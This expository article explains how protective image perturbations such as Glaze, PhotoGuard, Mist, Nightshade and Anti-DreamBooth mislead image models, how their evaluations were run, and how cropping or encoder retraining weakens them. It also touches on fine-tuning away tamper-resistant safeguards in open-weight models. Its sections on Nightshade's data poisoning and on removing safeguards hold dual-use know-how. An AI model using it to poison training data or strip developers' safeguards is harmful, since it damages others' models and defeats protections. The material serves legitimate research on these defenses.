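# Protective Image Perturbations Against AI Personalization, and What Their Fragility Shows About Tamper-Resistant Safeguards

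## What are image protections meant to stop?

An image protection is a small change that the owner of a picture makes to its pixels before posting it online. People should hardly notice the change. But if an AI image model learns from the picture or edits it, the result should be wrong, such as a stranger's face, a painting in a different style or a botched edit. Researchers call the change a cloak, a poison or a *protective perturbation*. The *protector* is the person or tool that adds it, and the *adversary* is whoever tries to use the picture against the protector's wishes.

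Artists have been the most visible users. For *Glaze*, the paper behind the best-known tool, Shan, Cryan and colleagues (2023) surveyed 1,207 people, nearly all of them full-time or freelance artists. Of the artists, 97% expected AI imitation to reduce some artists' job security. More than 95% posted their work online, and 53% of those expected to post less or take work down, although most independent artists find commissions by posting samples. Professional artists helped circulate the survey through their own networks, so it probably over-represents people already worried about AI. The dilemma is still real, and it also faces anyone who posts photographs of themselves, because people who can see a picture can also copy it into a model.

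### How a latent diffusion model makes a picture

Most protections target *latent diffusion models*, the design behind Stable Diffusion. Stable Diffusion is a family of *open-weight* image generators, meaning that anyone can download, run and alter their parameters. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann et al., 2021) introduced the design to save computing power. Earlier diffusion models worked on every pixel, and training the strongest of them often took hundreds of GPU days. The new design compresses the image first and runs the diffusion process on the compressed version.

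An *encoder* compresses an image $x$ into a smaller grid of numbers $z$, called the latent code. If the encoder shrinks each side by a factor of 8, a picture of 512 by 512 pixels becomes a grid of 64 by 64 positions with a few numbers at each. A matching *decoder* turns the code back into a picture. Rombach and colleagues train this pair first, so that the rebuilt picture looks like the original while the code drops fine detail that people barely perceive.

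The *denoiser* does the generating. During training, the computer takes the code of a real picture, mixes in random noise $\epsilon$, and has the denoiser predict which noise it added. The training loss is the squared error of that prediction:

$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, \tau(y))\|^2\,\right]$$

Here $z_t$ is the noisy code, $t$ sets how much noise it contains, and $\tau(y)$ is a numerical version of the caption $y$. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise, removes a little of the predicted noise at each step, and passes the finished code through the decoder. The caption affects every step because the denoiser's prediction depends on it.

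A protector can therefore target the encoder, so that it gives the picture a misleading code, or the denoiser, so that it learns something useless from training on the picture. Either way, the perturbation must be invisible to people but survive the encoder, which is designed partly to discard detail that people cannot see.

### Fine-tuning, single-image personalization and editing

*Personalization* means making an image model reproduce a particular person, object or style from a few example images. The classic method is *fine-tuning*, which means training an existing model further on a small set of new data. *DreamBooth* (Ruiz, Li and colleagues, 2022) needs only three to five casual snapshots of a subject. It captions each one with a rare string of characters followed by a class name such as "dog", and fine-tunes the whole model until the string stands for that particular dog. This training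 alone would make the model gradually forget what other dogs look like, so *DreamBooth* also trains it on dog pictures that the model generated beforehand. The process takes about five minutes on one data-center GPU. A user can then ask for pictures of the same dog in front of the Acropolis or getting a haircut.

Two less demanding methods change less of the model. *An Image is Worth One Word* (2022) introduced *textual inversion*, which leaves the model unchanged and searches for a new "pseudo-word" that makes it draw the subject. The pseudo-word is a point in the space where the model represents text. This method is weaker. In a user study by Ruiz and colleagues, people preferred DreamBooth's likeness of the subject 68% of the time and textual inversion's 22%. *LoRA* (2021), developed for language models, freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to each layer, written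 as the product of two thin matrices. For a layer with 1,000 by 1,000 weights, a correction of rank 4 needs 8,000 trainable numbers instead of a million. The resulting files are small and easy to share, and LoRA became a standard way for home users to copy an artist's style.

Personalization that targets an artist's style is called *style mimicry*. Imitating a well-known painter hardly requires fine-tuning. Typing the name of Greg Rutkowski, a Polish fantasy artist, into a stock model was enough to get pictures in his style, because the training data already contained many of his works under his name. To imitate other artists, an adversary fine-tunes a model on their work. Shan and colleagues found that 20 pieces and less than 20 minutes on a cheap consumer graphics card were enough. They showed artists the output of such models next to the originals, and 77% rated the imitation successful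 or very successful.

Fine-tuning requires a training run, which a perturbed photograph can spoil, but newer methods need no new training run for each person. *InstantID* (2024) adds a plug-in module to an existing model and produces portraits of a person in any style from one photograph of their face. *HiFi-Portrait* (2025) notes that methods of this kind work within seconds, because their developers did all the training in advance on large collections of other people's pictures. These methods commonly use a face-recognition network to turn the photograph into numbers. A perturbation that misleads only Stable Diffusion's encoder may therefore fail to mislead the face-recognition network.

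The last use is editing, in which the adversary supplies someone's photograph and a text prompt, and the model changes the picture to fit the prompt. In a latent diffusion model, the encoder turns the photograph into a code. The model then adds noise to all or part of that code and removes the noise, guided by the prompt. This can change a person's clothes while keeping the background. The adversary doesn't have to train anything, and with a commercial editor doesn't need a graphics card either. In early 2026, people used xAI's chatbot Grok in this way to undress women in photographs.

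### How to compute a perturbation

Protective perturbations borrow their mathematics from attacks on image classifiers. An *adversarial perturbation* is a small change to an input, computed so that a model's output goes badly wrong. The *budget* limits its size. Usually the budget is the largest change allowed to any pixel value, and since brightness runs from 0 to 255, researchers write it as a fraction such as 8/255, about 3% of the full range. (Glaze limits a measure of perceived difference instead.)

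The standard way to find such a change is *projected gradient descent*, which *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) credits to Madry and colleagues. The protector picks a loss $L$ that is low when the model's output is wrong in the desired way, and repeats one update:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^{t} - \alpha \cdot \operatorname{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(x^{t})\right)\right)$$

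The sign of the gradient $\nabla_x L$ at each pixel shows whether brightening that pixel would raise or lower the loss. The update uses only this sign and moves each pixel by a fixed step $\alpha$ in the direction that lowers the loss. The projection $\Pi$ then pulls back any pixel that has left the budget or the valid brightness range. Attacks on classifiers use a plus sign instead of the minus, because the attacker wants to raise the classifier's error.

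Suppose an image has three gray pixels with brightness 100, 150 and 200, and a toy encoder turns them into a single number, the code $z = 2x_1 - 3x_2 + x_3$. The original image's code is $200 - 450 + 200 = -50$. The protector wants a code of $+50$, with a budget of 8 and a step of 5. The loss is $(z-50)^2$, and its initial gradient is $(-400, 600, -200)$, so the protector can lower the loss by brightening the first and third pixels and darkening the second.

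| | Pixels | Code $z$ |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 100, 150, 200 | −50 |
| After the first step | 105, 145, 205 | −20 |
| Second step, before projection | 110, 140, 210 | +10 |
| Second step, after projection | 108, 142, 208 | −2 |

Further steps change nothing, because every pixel has reached its limit. The protector has moved the code 48 of the intended 100 units. Brightening all three pixels by 8 would use the same budget but leave the code at exactly $-50$, because the effects of $+16$, $-24$ and $+8$ cancel.

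A color image of 512 by 512 pixels has 786,432 values. In a linear encoder whose weights are all of equal size, a change that pushes every value in the right direction moves the code about 887 times as far (the square root of 786,432) as a typical random change with the same budget. This is why a nearly invisible perturbation can have a large effect. Real encoders are not linear, so the right direction shifts as the picture changes, and the computer must recalculate the gradient at each step.

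Computing the perturbation requires full access to the model. This means knowing the model's structure and all its weights, which the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) lists among the method's assumptions. A protector rarely knows which model an adversary will use, so it computes the perturbation on a *surrogate model*, typically a public version of Stable Diffusion, and hopes for *transfer*, meaning that the perturbation also works on the adversary's model.

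### What each side controls

The roles can confuse readers who come from computer security. Mathematically, the protector is the attacker because it tries to make a model fail, but in every other respect it is a defender at a disadvantage.

A defender can alter the pixels of their own pictures before posting them, within the perturbation budget, but has no control over copies that are already online or pictures that friends and clients post. Methods like DreamBooth learn from a handful of images, so even a couple of unprotected ones could weaken the defense considerably.

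Once a protected picture is posted, the adversary controls everything that happens to it. Shan and colleagues assume an adversary who has the weights of a good image model, the artist's posted work, plenty of computing power, and knowledge of the protection tool. This adversary can resize or filter the pictures, choose another model, change the training method, or wait for a better attack. Waiting is the hardest to counter because the protector cannot update a picture that someone has already saved. The University of Chicago, where the Glaze team works, concedes on its page about the tool that a future algorithm may overcome today's techniques and leave previously protected art vulnerable.

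How much a protection helps depends on who the adversary is. A casual adversary downloads some pictures, runs a popular fine-tuning tool with its default settings, and gives up or moves to another artist if the results look bad. A determined one tries several methods and keeps whichever works. Suppose each of five methods had a 30% chance of defeating a protection, independently of the others. A casual adversary who tried one method would succeed 30% of the time, and a determined one who tried all five would succeed 83% of the time ($1 - 0.7^5$). Real methods are not independent, so the true gap will differ, but a protection's average performance across methods still overstates how well it works against someone who can choose among them. For this reason, security researchers insist on *adaptive evaluation*, in which the tester knows the defense and picks methods to defeat it.

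Developers of open-weight models face a similar problem. A developer may train a language model to refuse requests for help with weapons, or alter an image model so that it can no longer draw a certain person (*concept erasure*), but anyone who downloads the weights can try to undo this by fine-tuning the model. A *tamper-resistant safeguard* is a restriction that the developer builds into the weights, hoping it will survive such changes. Like someone protecting a picture, the developer acts once, cannot recall the copies, and faces people who can experiment in private for as long as they like. But the developer has far more freedom, because it can change the entire model, while the person protecting a picture can shift each pixel by only a few levels of brightness.

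### From Fawkes to Glaze 2.2

The first widely used tool, Fawkes, was designed to counter face recognition. Computer scientist Ben Zhao's lab at the University of Chicago released it in 2020. Fawkes perturbs portraits so that a recognition model trained on them learns the wrong features for that person. It had nearly 100,000 downloads by August 3 of that year, according to UChicago News' *A new tool to protect yourself against facial recognition software*, and more than 840,000 by May 2022. Zhao told UChicago CS, the computer science department's news service, that people might find short-term countermeasures but that such tools would keep "a significant role" in the long run. In later tests, newer recognition models could identify people despite the perturbations.

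Glaze grew out of Fawkes after Kim Van Deun, a digital fantasy artist who had heard of the face-recognition work, emailed to ask whether something similar might protect art. According to University of Chicago Magazine's *Poisoning the machine*, Zhao was baffled by the question at first and saw the point only months later, when image generators had spread. Shan and colleagues found that Fawkes did little against mimicry, even with highly visible cloaks. A face-recognition model keeps mostly what identifies a person, but an image generator has to keep enough to rebuild the whole picture, so the same shift in its features takes a larger perturbation. Glaze, which concentrates its changes on style, came out in March 2023 after three months of work.

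Other groups addressed the remaining uses in the same year. PhotoGuard was meant to prevent unauthorized editing, and Anti-DreamBooth was meant to prevent the fine-tuning of models on photographs of a person. In August 2023 the Chicago team added WebGlaze, a free online version, after learning that many artists work on phones and tablets and few own a powerful graphics card. In January 2024 it released a more aggressive tool, Nightshade. A model that trains on enough pictures altered with Nightshade should start to confuse their contents and draw, for instance, a cat when someone asks for a dog. The Week's *Nightshade* reported that people downloaded the tool more than 250,000 times in five days.

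Later in 2024, MIT Technology Review reported nearly 3.5 million downloads of Glaze and over 700,000 of Nightshade, and noted that the art-sharing platform Cara had integrated Glaze. In mid-2025, the University of Cambridge gave a combined figure of almost nine million. LightBox Expo's speaker biography, *Ben Y. Zhao*, gives the newest count, more than 13 million across 170 countries. An artist who installs each new version may appear in these totals several times, and there have been many versions. The University of Chicago's *Protecting Artists from Generative AI* lists Glaze 2.2 as the current Windows version.

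## How do Glaze and PhotoGuard work?

Glaze and PhotoGuard both use gradients to find a small change to a picture that moves its latent code. Glaze moves an artwork's code toward the code of the same scene in another style, so that a model fine-tuned on the artwork learns the wrong style. PhotoGuard moves a photograph's code toward that of a plain gray image, so that an editing model has little to work from. AdvDM, Mist and Nightshade, which appeared within about a year of them, use similar methods for somewhat different purposes.

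### Glaze's three steps

When a tool pushes an artwork's code toward another picture, much of the change goes into features unrelated to style, such as the shape and position of objects. Suppose the code had ten features, nine for content and one for style, and another artist's picture differed from the original equally in all ten. If the perturbation could move the code a distance of 10 units, moving it straight toward that picture would shift the style feature by only about 3.2 units ($10/\sqrt{10}$). Moving it toward a target that differed only in style would shift that feature by the full 10.

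Nobody has a formula that separates style from content. Shan and colleagues point out that impressionism probably depends more on color and cubism more on shape. They therefore have an image model repaint the artwork in a different style. The copy shows the same scene, so most of the difference between the two images' codes should be in style.

Glaze first picks a target style. It computes an average code for each candidate style and for the artist's own work, ranks the candidates by their distance from the artist's code, and chooses at random among those between the 50th and 75th percentiles. A style too similar to the artist's would be useless, because few people would notice if an imitation of an impressionist came out looking fauvist. The experiments used 1,119 candidate styles.

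Second, Stable Diffusion repaints the artwork $x$ in the target style $T$. The artist never posts this copy, $\Omega(x,T)$, because it serves only as a target.

Third, Glaze looks for the perturbation $\delta$ that minimizes

$$\|\Phi(x+\delta) - \Phi(\Omega(x,T))\|_2^2 + \alpha \cdot \max(\mathrm{LPIPS}(\delta) - p,\ 0)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the encoder, and the first term is the squared distance between the codes of the protected artwork and the repainted copy. The second term penalizes visible change. LPIPS estimates how different two pictures look to a person by comparing a neural network's responses to them. The penalty is zero while the estimate stays below the limit $p$, and grows in proportion to the excess above it. Glaze can therefore change some pixels a lot if the picture as a whole still looks the same. With $p = 0.05$, the team's usual setting, protecting a picture took an average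 of 1.2 minutes on a powerful graphics card and 7.3 minutes on an ordinary processor.

When an adversary fine-tunes a model on such pictures, the model learns to associate the artist's name with the shifted codes. The shift doesn't have to reach the target to work. A face-recognition model outputs a single name, so a small shift often leaves its output unchanged. An image generator has no such threshold, and Shan and colleagues argue that any shift will produce a blend of the two styles. A realistic portrait with Van Gogh's thick brushstrokes, for example, is of little use to someone who wants to copy the portraitist. If this is right, a perturbation that an adversary has weakened should still do some damage.

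### What artists thought of the imitations

The Glaze team tested it on 26 to 34 unpublished pieces from each of four working artists and 30 paintings by each of 195 historical artists. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on 80% of an artist's pieces, with or without Glaze applied, and used it to generate new images from captions of the rest.

Artists then judged the results. The first survey reached 1,156 artists, and 151 of them completed a longer follow-up. For each attempt at mimicry, raters saw four originals and four imitations and scored the protection on a five-point scale. The table gives the share who chose "successful" or "very successful".

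| Situation | Protection rated successful |
|---|---|
| No Glaze, working artists | 4.6% |
| Glaze, working artists | 94.3% |
| Glaze, historical artists | 93.3% |
| Adversary's model has a different encoder | 90.2% or more |
| Artist protected only a quarter of the pictures | 87.2% |
| Scenario.gg, a commercial service whose model was unknown to the team | 92.1% or more |
| Adversary adds noise or compresses the pictures | 87.4% or more |
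| Adversary also cleans up the finished imitations | 85.3% or more |
| Adversary retrains the encoder to ignore Glaze | 88.7% or more |

An automated classifier gave similar results, placing 96.4% of the imitations of working artists outside the artist's genre when the artist had used Glaze, compared with 2.4% when the artist had not. The repainted copy also seems to matter. When Shan and colleagues adapted three earlier tools, Fawkes, LowKey and PhotoGuard, to the same encoder and the same limit on visible change, the best of them (Fawkes) reached only 41.0%.

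Stronger perturbations added little protection. Raising the limit $p$ from 0.05 to 0.2 increased the success rate from 93.3% to 96.1%, but made the changes plainly visible. More than 92% of the artists were willing to post pictures with the weaker setting, and about a third with the stronger one. The team was surprised that even a third were willing, but many artists explained that they already watermark their work or post it at low resolution.

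The main weakness of this evaluation is that its scores mix two outcomes, imitations in the wrong style and imitations that are bad pictures. An ugly imitation counts as a success for Glaze even if Glaze didn't make it ugly. In tests on DALL·E-mega, an open model that draws less well than Stable Diffusion, raters called the protection of working artists successful 31.9% of the time when there was no protection.

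This may not matter to an artist, since a bad imitation is hard to sell, but it makes the countermeasure results look stronger than they are. A model trained on noisy pictures learns to make noisy pictures, so an adversary who adds noise to hide the perturbation gets poor imitations, which then count in Glaze's favor. The team ran denoising and upscaling tools on the finished imitations, but they tested restoring the artworks *before* training only once, with a smoothing filter that someone had published after Glaze came out. The imitations still looked wrong, but the team showed only examples and gave no ratings.

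Retraining the encoder was a more serious attempt. The adversary collects pairs of original and protected artworks, and trains the encoder until both versions get the same code:

$$\min_{\Phi}\ \|\Phi(x_{\text{protected}}) - \Phi(x_{\text{original}})\|_2^2$$

This changes what the codes mean, so the adversary must then retrain the decoder and generator to match. As this training went on, the target style faded from the imitations, but their quality also fell, and most raters still considered the protection successful.

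Shan and colleagues also considered an adversary who keeps generating pictures in the hope that one copies the style. They generated 100 pictures for each prompt and looked for any that fell into the artist's genre. They found at least one for 4.3% of prompts, and over 94% of raters judged that even these pictures failed to copy the style. An adversary could instead try to spot the protected pictures and leave them out of training, but a standard outlier detector found fewer than 53% of them.

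The team concedes that established artists benefit least, since an adversary can train on the old, unprotected work already in circulation. According to the University of Chicago page, the changes are easier to see on flat colors and smooth backgrounds, and Glaze does little or nothing for styles that a base model already knows, such as Van Gogh's. Glaze still reached 93.3% for historical artists in an experiment where the adversary fine-tuned the model on protected paintings, which probably damaged the model's existing knowledge of the style. A real adversary who wants a Van Gogh can skip the fine-tuning and use the stock model.

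### PhotoGuard's encoder and diffusion attacks

PhotoGuard is designed to protect images from AI editing. In *Raising the Cost of Malicious AI-Powered Image Editing*, Salman, Khaddaj and colleagues (2023) accept that a determined person can always fake a picture in Photoshop. They want to stop AI from making this easier, and propose two methods, both of which they call "attacks".

The *encoder attack* solves

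$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le b}\ \|\mathcal{E}(x+\delta) - z_{\text{target}}\|_2^2$$

where $\mathcal{E}$ is the encoder, $b$ is the budget (16/255 in their experiments) and $z_{\text{target}}$ is the code of, for example, a gray image. This is the toy example from the previous section with a real encoder and a whole grid of numbers as the goal. The perturbation gives the photograph a code close to that of the gray image, and the model starts its edit from there.

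The model still follows the prompt, though. Salman and colleagues started with a photograph of two men watching tennis and asked for "two men in a wedding". After the encoder attack, the edited picture had visible flaws, but the men were wearing wedding suits.

The *diffusion attack* aims at the finished edit instead:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le b}\ \|f(x+\delta) - x_{\text{target}}\|_2^2$$

Here $f$ is the whole editing process, from the encoder through repeated denoising under the prompt to the decoder. The protector looks for a perturbation that makes the final image gray. Since $f$ includes the prompt's effect, a good perturbation suppresses that effect too. In the tennis example, the suits disappeared.

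The diffusion attack takes far more computing resources than the encoder attack. Finding the gradient means tracing the result back through every operation that produced it, which normally requires keeping the intermediate results in memory. The encoder attack involves one pass through one network, while the diffusion attack runs the denoiser again at every step, so the memory needed grows with the number of steps. The full process did not fit on a data-center graphics card with 40 GB of memory, so PhotoGuard traced the gradient through only a few steps. The protector therefore works with an approximation of the edit an adversary would run, and can't know what prompt the adversary will type.

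For the evaluation, the team made 60 edits with Stable Diffusion 1.5. For each photograph, they searched for random starting noise that gave a realistic edit of the unprotected version. They reused that noise on the protected version so any difference between the two edits would come from the perturbation. As a baseline, they added random noise to the photographs at the same strength as the perturbation.

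| Change to the photograph | FID (higher = more different) | SSIM (lower = more different) |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 82.6 | 0.75 |
| Encoder attack | 130.6 | 0.58 |
| Diffusion attack | 167.6 | 0.50 |

FID compares the overall statistics of two sets of pictures and is zero if they match. SSIM compares the structure of two pictures and is 1 if they are identical. The paper's nine other measures all put the three rows in the same order.

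The ranking is clear, but the size of the effect is harder to judge. Salman and colleagues describe the edits after random noise as almost identical to the originals, yet random noise alone lowered SSIM by 0.25, half as much as the diffusion attack did. These measures also show only that the edit changed, and an edit can differ a great deal from the one the adversary would otherwise have got and still be a convincing fake. In a more relevant test, a model that compares images with text rated the edited pictures as matching their prompts less well after the diffusion attack. The example pictures look badly broken, but unlike the Glaze team, Salman and colleagues did not ask people to rate the results.

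Reusing the starting noise is a good way to isolate the effect of the perturbation, but it also favors the protector, because the team searched for noise that worked well on the unprotected photograph. An adversary would search for noise that works on the protected one.

Salman and colleagues expect that cropping, rotating or filtering a protected photograph could make the perturbation ineffective, but they report no experiments on this. They hope that techniques for making perturbations more robust will help. They also write that no perturbation transfers perfectly. They see no purely technical way to guarantee protection against future models, so they want developers to cooperate. MIT EECS's *Using AI to protect against AI image manipulation*, an article from the team's own university, also says that PhotoGuard is not a panacea.

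### Attacking the denoiser with AdvDM and Mist

AdvDM, which Liang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Example Does Good*, developed to protect paintings, targets the denoiser instead of the encoder. It changes the picture so that the denoiser's prediction error rises:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le b}\ \mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\left[\,\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t)\|^2\,\right]$$

where $z_t$ is the code of the perturbed picture after adding noise. Roughly speaking, this turns the picture into one that the model considers very unlikely to be real. The computer can't average over every possible noise pattern, so at each gradient step it draws one pattern and one noise level at random. The denoiser runs only once per step, which makes AdvDM much lighter than a chain of denoising steps. With 40 steps, a small picture of 256 by 256 pixels took about six seconds.

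Liang and colleagues tested AdvDM mainly against textual inversion. They measured *precision*, roughly the share of generated pictures that could pass for members of the original set. For photographs of airplanes, precision fell from 0.66 to 0.09 with a budget of 4/255, and to 0.04 with 8/255. More computation helped, but with diminishing returns. Using 1,000 steps instead of 40 took 26 times as long and raised FID from 186 to 212.

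They also tested two other perturbations. One computed against an ordinary image classifier barely changed FID (57, against 55 for unprotected photographs), so the choice of network to attack matters a great deal. An attack on the encoder alone did almost as well as AdvDM, with an FID of 175 against 186, and was slightly better on precision. Part of the case for AdvDM is that it distorted the shapes and colors of the airplanes themselves, while the encoder attack mostly added noise to the background.

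Liang and Wu (2023), in *Mist*, combined the two losses:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le b}\ w \cdot L_{\text{denoise}}(x+\delta) - \|\mathcal{E}(y) - \mathcal{E}(x+\delta)\|_2$$

The first term is AdvDM's denoising error, weighted by $w$. The second pulls the picture's code toward that of a target image $y$. Of the four target images tested, a black one worked worst. The paper recommends high-contrast targets and uses a dense pattern made of the word "MIST".

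The losses were combined because each suits a different kind of personalization. Textual inversion leaves the model's weights unchanged, so a picture that is hard to denoise remains so. DreamBooth retrains the denoiser, which can then adapt to the picture, but it normally leaves the encoder unchanged, so the picture's code is still misleading. The precision scores for imitations of Van Gogh support this. Lower scores mean better protection, and "cropped" means that the adversary trimmed the edges of the pictures and enlarged what remained before training.

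| Loss | Textual inversion | Textual inversion, cropped | DreamBooth | DreamBooth, cropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Denoising only | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.38 | 0.96 |
| Encoder only | 0.04 | 0.72 | 0.26 | 0.58 |
| Both (default weight) | 0.22 | 0.44 | 0.10 | 0.72 |

On uncropped pictures, the combination was the best of the three against DreamBooth and the worst against textual inversion. Changing the weight $w$ affected the results without a clear pattern, and Liang and Wu suspect that the two losses partly interfere with each other. Each score comes from only 50 generated pictures, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

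The effect of cropping is too large to dismiss. In Liang and Wu's own table, cropping raised precision under DreamBooth from 0.10 to 0.72, most of the way to the 0.88 of unprotected paintings. They still conclude from example pictures that Mist worked after cropping, while Glaze and random noise did not. Mist also had a budget of 17/255, about twice AdvDM's. The cropping result was an early sign, from the developers of one of these tools, that a very simple change to a picture can undo much of its protection.

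### Nightshade and models trained on scraped pictures

Glaze and Mist are designed to work against an adversary who fine-tunes a model on perhaps 10 to 20 pictures by one artist, most of them protected. Nightshade is designed to work against a company that trains a model for general use on millions of pictures collected from the web. Perturbed pictures will be a tiny part of such a collection, so one might expect them to have no effect.

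*Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023) found that a small number of altered pictures can affect a model trained on a large collection, because the model learns each concept from only a small part of its data. In LAION-Aesthetic, a popular collection of 600 million captioned pictures, about 0.1% of captions contain the word "dog". More than 92% of the concepts the paper counted appear in less than 0.04% of the captions. To corrupt how a model draws dogs, an attacker only has to outweigh the pictures of dogs and closely related things.

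The crude way to make a model draw cats when prompted for dogs is to post pictures of cats with captions about dogs. With 1,000 of these pairs, the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time, but a standard filter that checks whether captions fit their pictures caught 89% of the pairs. Nightshade hides the mismatch. It starts with real photographs of dogs whose captions are clearly about dogs, and generates target images by repeatedly prompting an image model with "a photo of a cat". It then perturbs each dog photograph until its code is close to that of one of the generated cats. The objective has the same form as Glaze's, with the generated cat in place of the repainted artwork and a slightly looser limit on visible change ($p = 0.07$).

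A person sees a dog with a correct caption, but the image model trains on the encoding of a cat paired with the word "dog". Generated images of a typical cat make better targets than photographs of real cats because they are much more uniform, so the poisoned images all change the model in a similar way. Photographs vary so much that their effects on training partly cancel.

The team attacked 121 concepts, mostly by updating an existing model on 100,000 clean pictures mixed with poisoned ones. About 100 poisoned pictures were usually enough to change a concept, compared with 800 for Glaze. The damage also spread to related words, so a user could not get around a corrupted "dog" by asking for a "husky". With 200 poisoned pictures, the attack succeeded at least 72% of the time even when the team had computed the perturbations on a different model than the one they attacked.

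These numbers depend on the size of the update. When the team trained a model from scratch, Nightshade needed poisoned pictures equal to about 2% of the clean pictures related to the concept. If the same ratio held for all of LAION-Aesthetic, where about 600,000 captions contain the word "dog", corrupting that concept would take at least 12,000 poisoned pictures. That is feasible for a large group of artists who agree on a target, but not for one person. After the team poisoned 250 concepts at once, the model produced bad images for any prompt, but this took 25,000 poisoned pictures, or 100 per concept.

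The caption filter that had caught 89% of the mislabeled pictures caught only 47% of Nightshade's, and removing those lowered the attack's success by less than 4%. The filter uses a different kind of network from the image generator, and the perturbation has little effect on it, so it still classifies the photograph as a dog. Shan, Ding and colleagues acknowledge that a company could build a filter that responds to images more as its generator does, and that this might work better, but they did not test it.

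Shan, Ding and colleagues intend Nightshade as a deterrent. They hope the risk of a spoiled model will push companies to respect artists' wishes or pay for licenses. A company that notices the damage can go back to an earlier version of its model, but loses whatever it gained from the new training. The researchers argue that even a perfect detector would serve the artists, because companies would use it to leave the artists' pictures out of training. This holds only if companies discard the pictures they detect, and a company that could remove the perturbation would have no reason to discard them.

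## How does Anti-DreamBooth protect photos of a person?

*Anti-DreamBooth* (Le, Phung and colleagues, 2023) perturbs photos of a person so that a model fine-tuned on them generates distorted faces, strangers or no face at all. This is harder than PhotoGuard's problem because DreamBooth trains the model on the perturbed photos, and the model can learn to fit the perturbation. PhotoGuard protects photos from an editing model that stays fixed, so it can look for a perturbation that misleads that one model.

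### The two-level problem

Suppose each photo is a single number, and the model stores one number, which fine-tuning sets to the average of the training photos. The loss is the squared difference between a photo and the stored number. The person's face is a 3 in every photo, the model starts at 0, and the protector can shift each photo by at most 1. Shifting every photo to 4 raises the starting model's loss the most, from 9 to 16, but fine-tuning then moves the stored number to 4, and the loss on the protected photos falls to zero. The only lasting damage is that the model draws a 4 instead of a 3. If the protector instead shifts half the photos to 4 and half to 2, the average is still 3, so the fine-tuned model draws a 3 as if the photos were unprotected.

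The protector therefore has to aim at the model as it will be after training. For photos $x^{(i)}$ with perturbations $\delta^{(i)}$ and a budget $\eta$, the problem is

$$\max_{\delta}\ \sum_i L_{\text{cond}}(\theta^*, x^{(i)}) \quad \text{where} \quad \theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_i L_{\text{db}}(\theta,\ x^{(i)}+\delta^{(i)}), \quad \|\delta^{(i)}\|_\infty \le \eta$$

The first part is the protector's goal, which is for the trained model to have a large denoising error $L_{\text{cond}}$ on the *clean* photos, meaning that it has failed to learn the person. The second part is the adversary's training run, which produces the weights $\theta^*$ that minimize DreamBooth's loss $L_{\text{db}}$ on the protected photos. This loss is the denoising error on the person's photos plus the error on generic pictures of people.

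Denoising error is a proxy for how well the photos are protected. A defense can succeed because the generated pictures are ugly, show no recognizable person, or show the wrong person, and Le and colleagues found no single formula that covers all three.

Even this version takes too much computation to solve directly. One DreamBooth run took 15 minutes on a data-center graphics card, so trying 100 sets of perturbations would take 25 hours. Computing an exact gradient would require tracing the result back through all 1,000 training steps. Le and colleagues instead proposed two algorithms that approximate the adversary's model.

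### Fixed and alternating surrogates

Both algorithms need a few clean photos of the person, which the protector keeps private and which can differ from the photos that need protection. Both use projected gradient descent to raise a surrogate model's denoising error, at one random noise level per step, much as AdvDM does.

The simpler algorithm, *fully-trained surrogate model guidance* (FSMG), fine-tunes a surrogate on the clean reference photos once and then freezes it. The protector can reuse this surrogate whenever the person has new photos to post. The weakness of FSMG is that the surrogate learned the face from clean photos, while the adversary's model will learn it from protected ones.

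*Alternating surrogate and perturbation learning* (ASPL) tries to correct this by training the surrogate and the perturbation in turns. One round has four steps:

1. Make a copy $\theta'$ of the current surrogate $\theta$.
2. Fine-tune the copy on the clean reference photos, so that it knows the person's face.
3. Adjust each perturbation $\delta^{(i)}$, within the budget, to raise the copy's error $L_{\text{cond}}(\theta', x^{(i)}+\delta^{(i)})$.
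4. Drop the copy and fine-tune the original surrogate $\theta$ on the newly perturbed photos.

The surrogate that carries over from round to round trains only on protected photos, as the adversary's model does. It learns to fit the current perturbations, so the next round must produce ones that still cause errors. Fifty rounds took about five minutes, compared with two minutes for FSMG.

As a further shortcut, both algorithms raise the error on the protected photos, although the formal problem is to raise the error on clean photos after training. There is no guarantee that the first will achieve the second, so the evidence that Anti-DreamBooth works comes from experiments.

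*Rethinking and Red-Teaming Protective Perturbation in Personalized Diffusion Models* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) offers a plausible explanation of why the perturbation works. DreamBooth's captions contain a rare string, "sks" in these tests, that means little to the model before fine-tuning. Liu, Chen and colleagues argue that the model attaches this string to the perturbation's pattern instead of the face, because the pattern is easier to learn. They found that a network trained to match pictures with text was more likely to classify perturbed portraits as "noise" than as a person. Random noise of the same strength did not disrupt the fine-tuning.

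### Results on two face datasets

Le and colleagues tested the algorithms on 50 people from each of two datasets, VGGFace2 and CelebA-HQ. Each person had four clean reference photos, four photos to protect, and four more clean photos for a later test. The default budget was 0.05, which is about 13/255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1. The adversary fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on the four protected photos and generated 30 pictures per prompt.

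The first measure is the share of generated pictures in which a face detector finds no face. The second is a similarity score from a face-recognition network, which compares each detected face with the person's clean photos. The table shows both measures for the training caption, "a photo of sks person", and for a new prompt, "a dslr portrait of sks person".

| Dataset and protection | No face, training caption | Similarity, training caption | No face, new prompt | Similarity, new prompt |
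|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGGFace2, none | 7% | 0.63 | 21% | 0.48 |
| VGGFace2, FSMG | 56% | 0.33 | 62% | 0.29 |
| VGGFace2, ASPL | 63% | 0.33 | 76% | 0.28 |
| CelebA-HQ, none | 10% | 0.68 | 26% | 0.44 |
| CelebA-HQ, FSMG | 34% | 0.48 | 35% | 0.36 |
| CelebA-HQ, ASPL | 31% | 0.50 | 34% | 0.39 |

ASPL was somewhat better than FSMG on VGGFace2 and slightly worse on CelebA-HQ. Le and colleagues nevertheless call ASPL their best method and use it in their main follow-up tests. Results differed much more between the datasets than between the algorithms.

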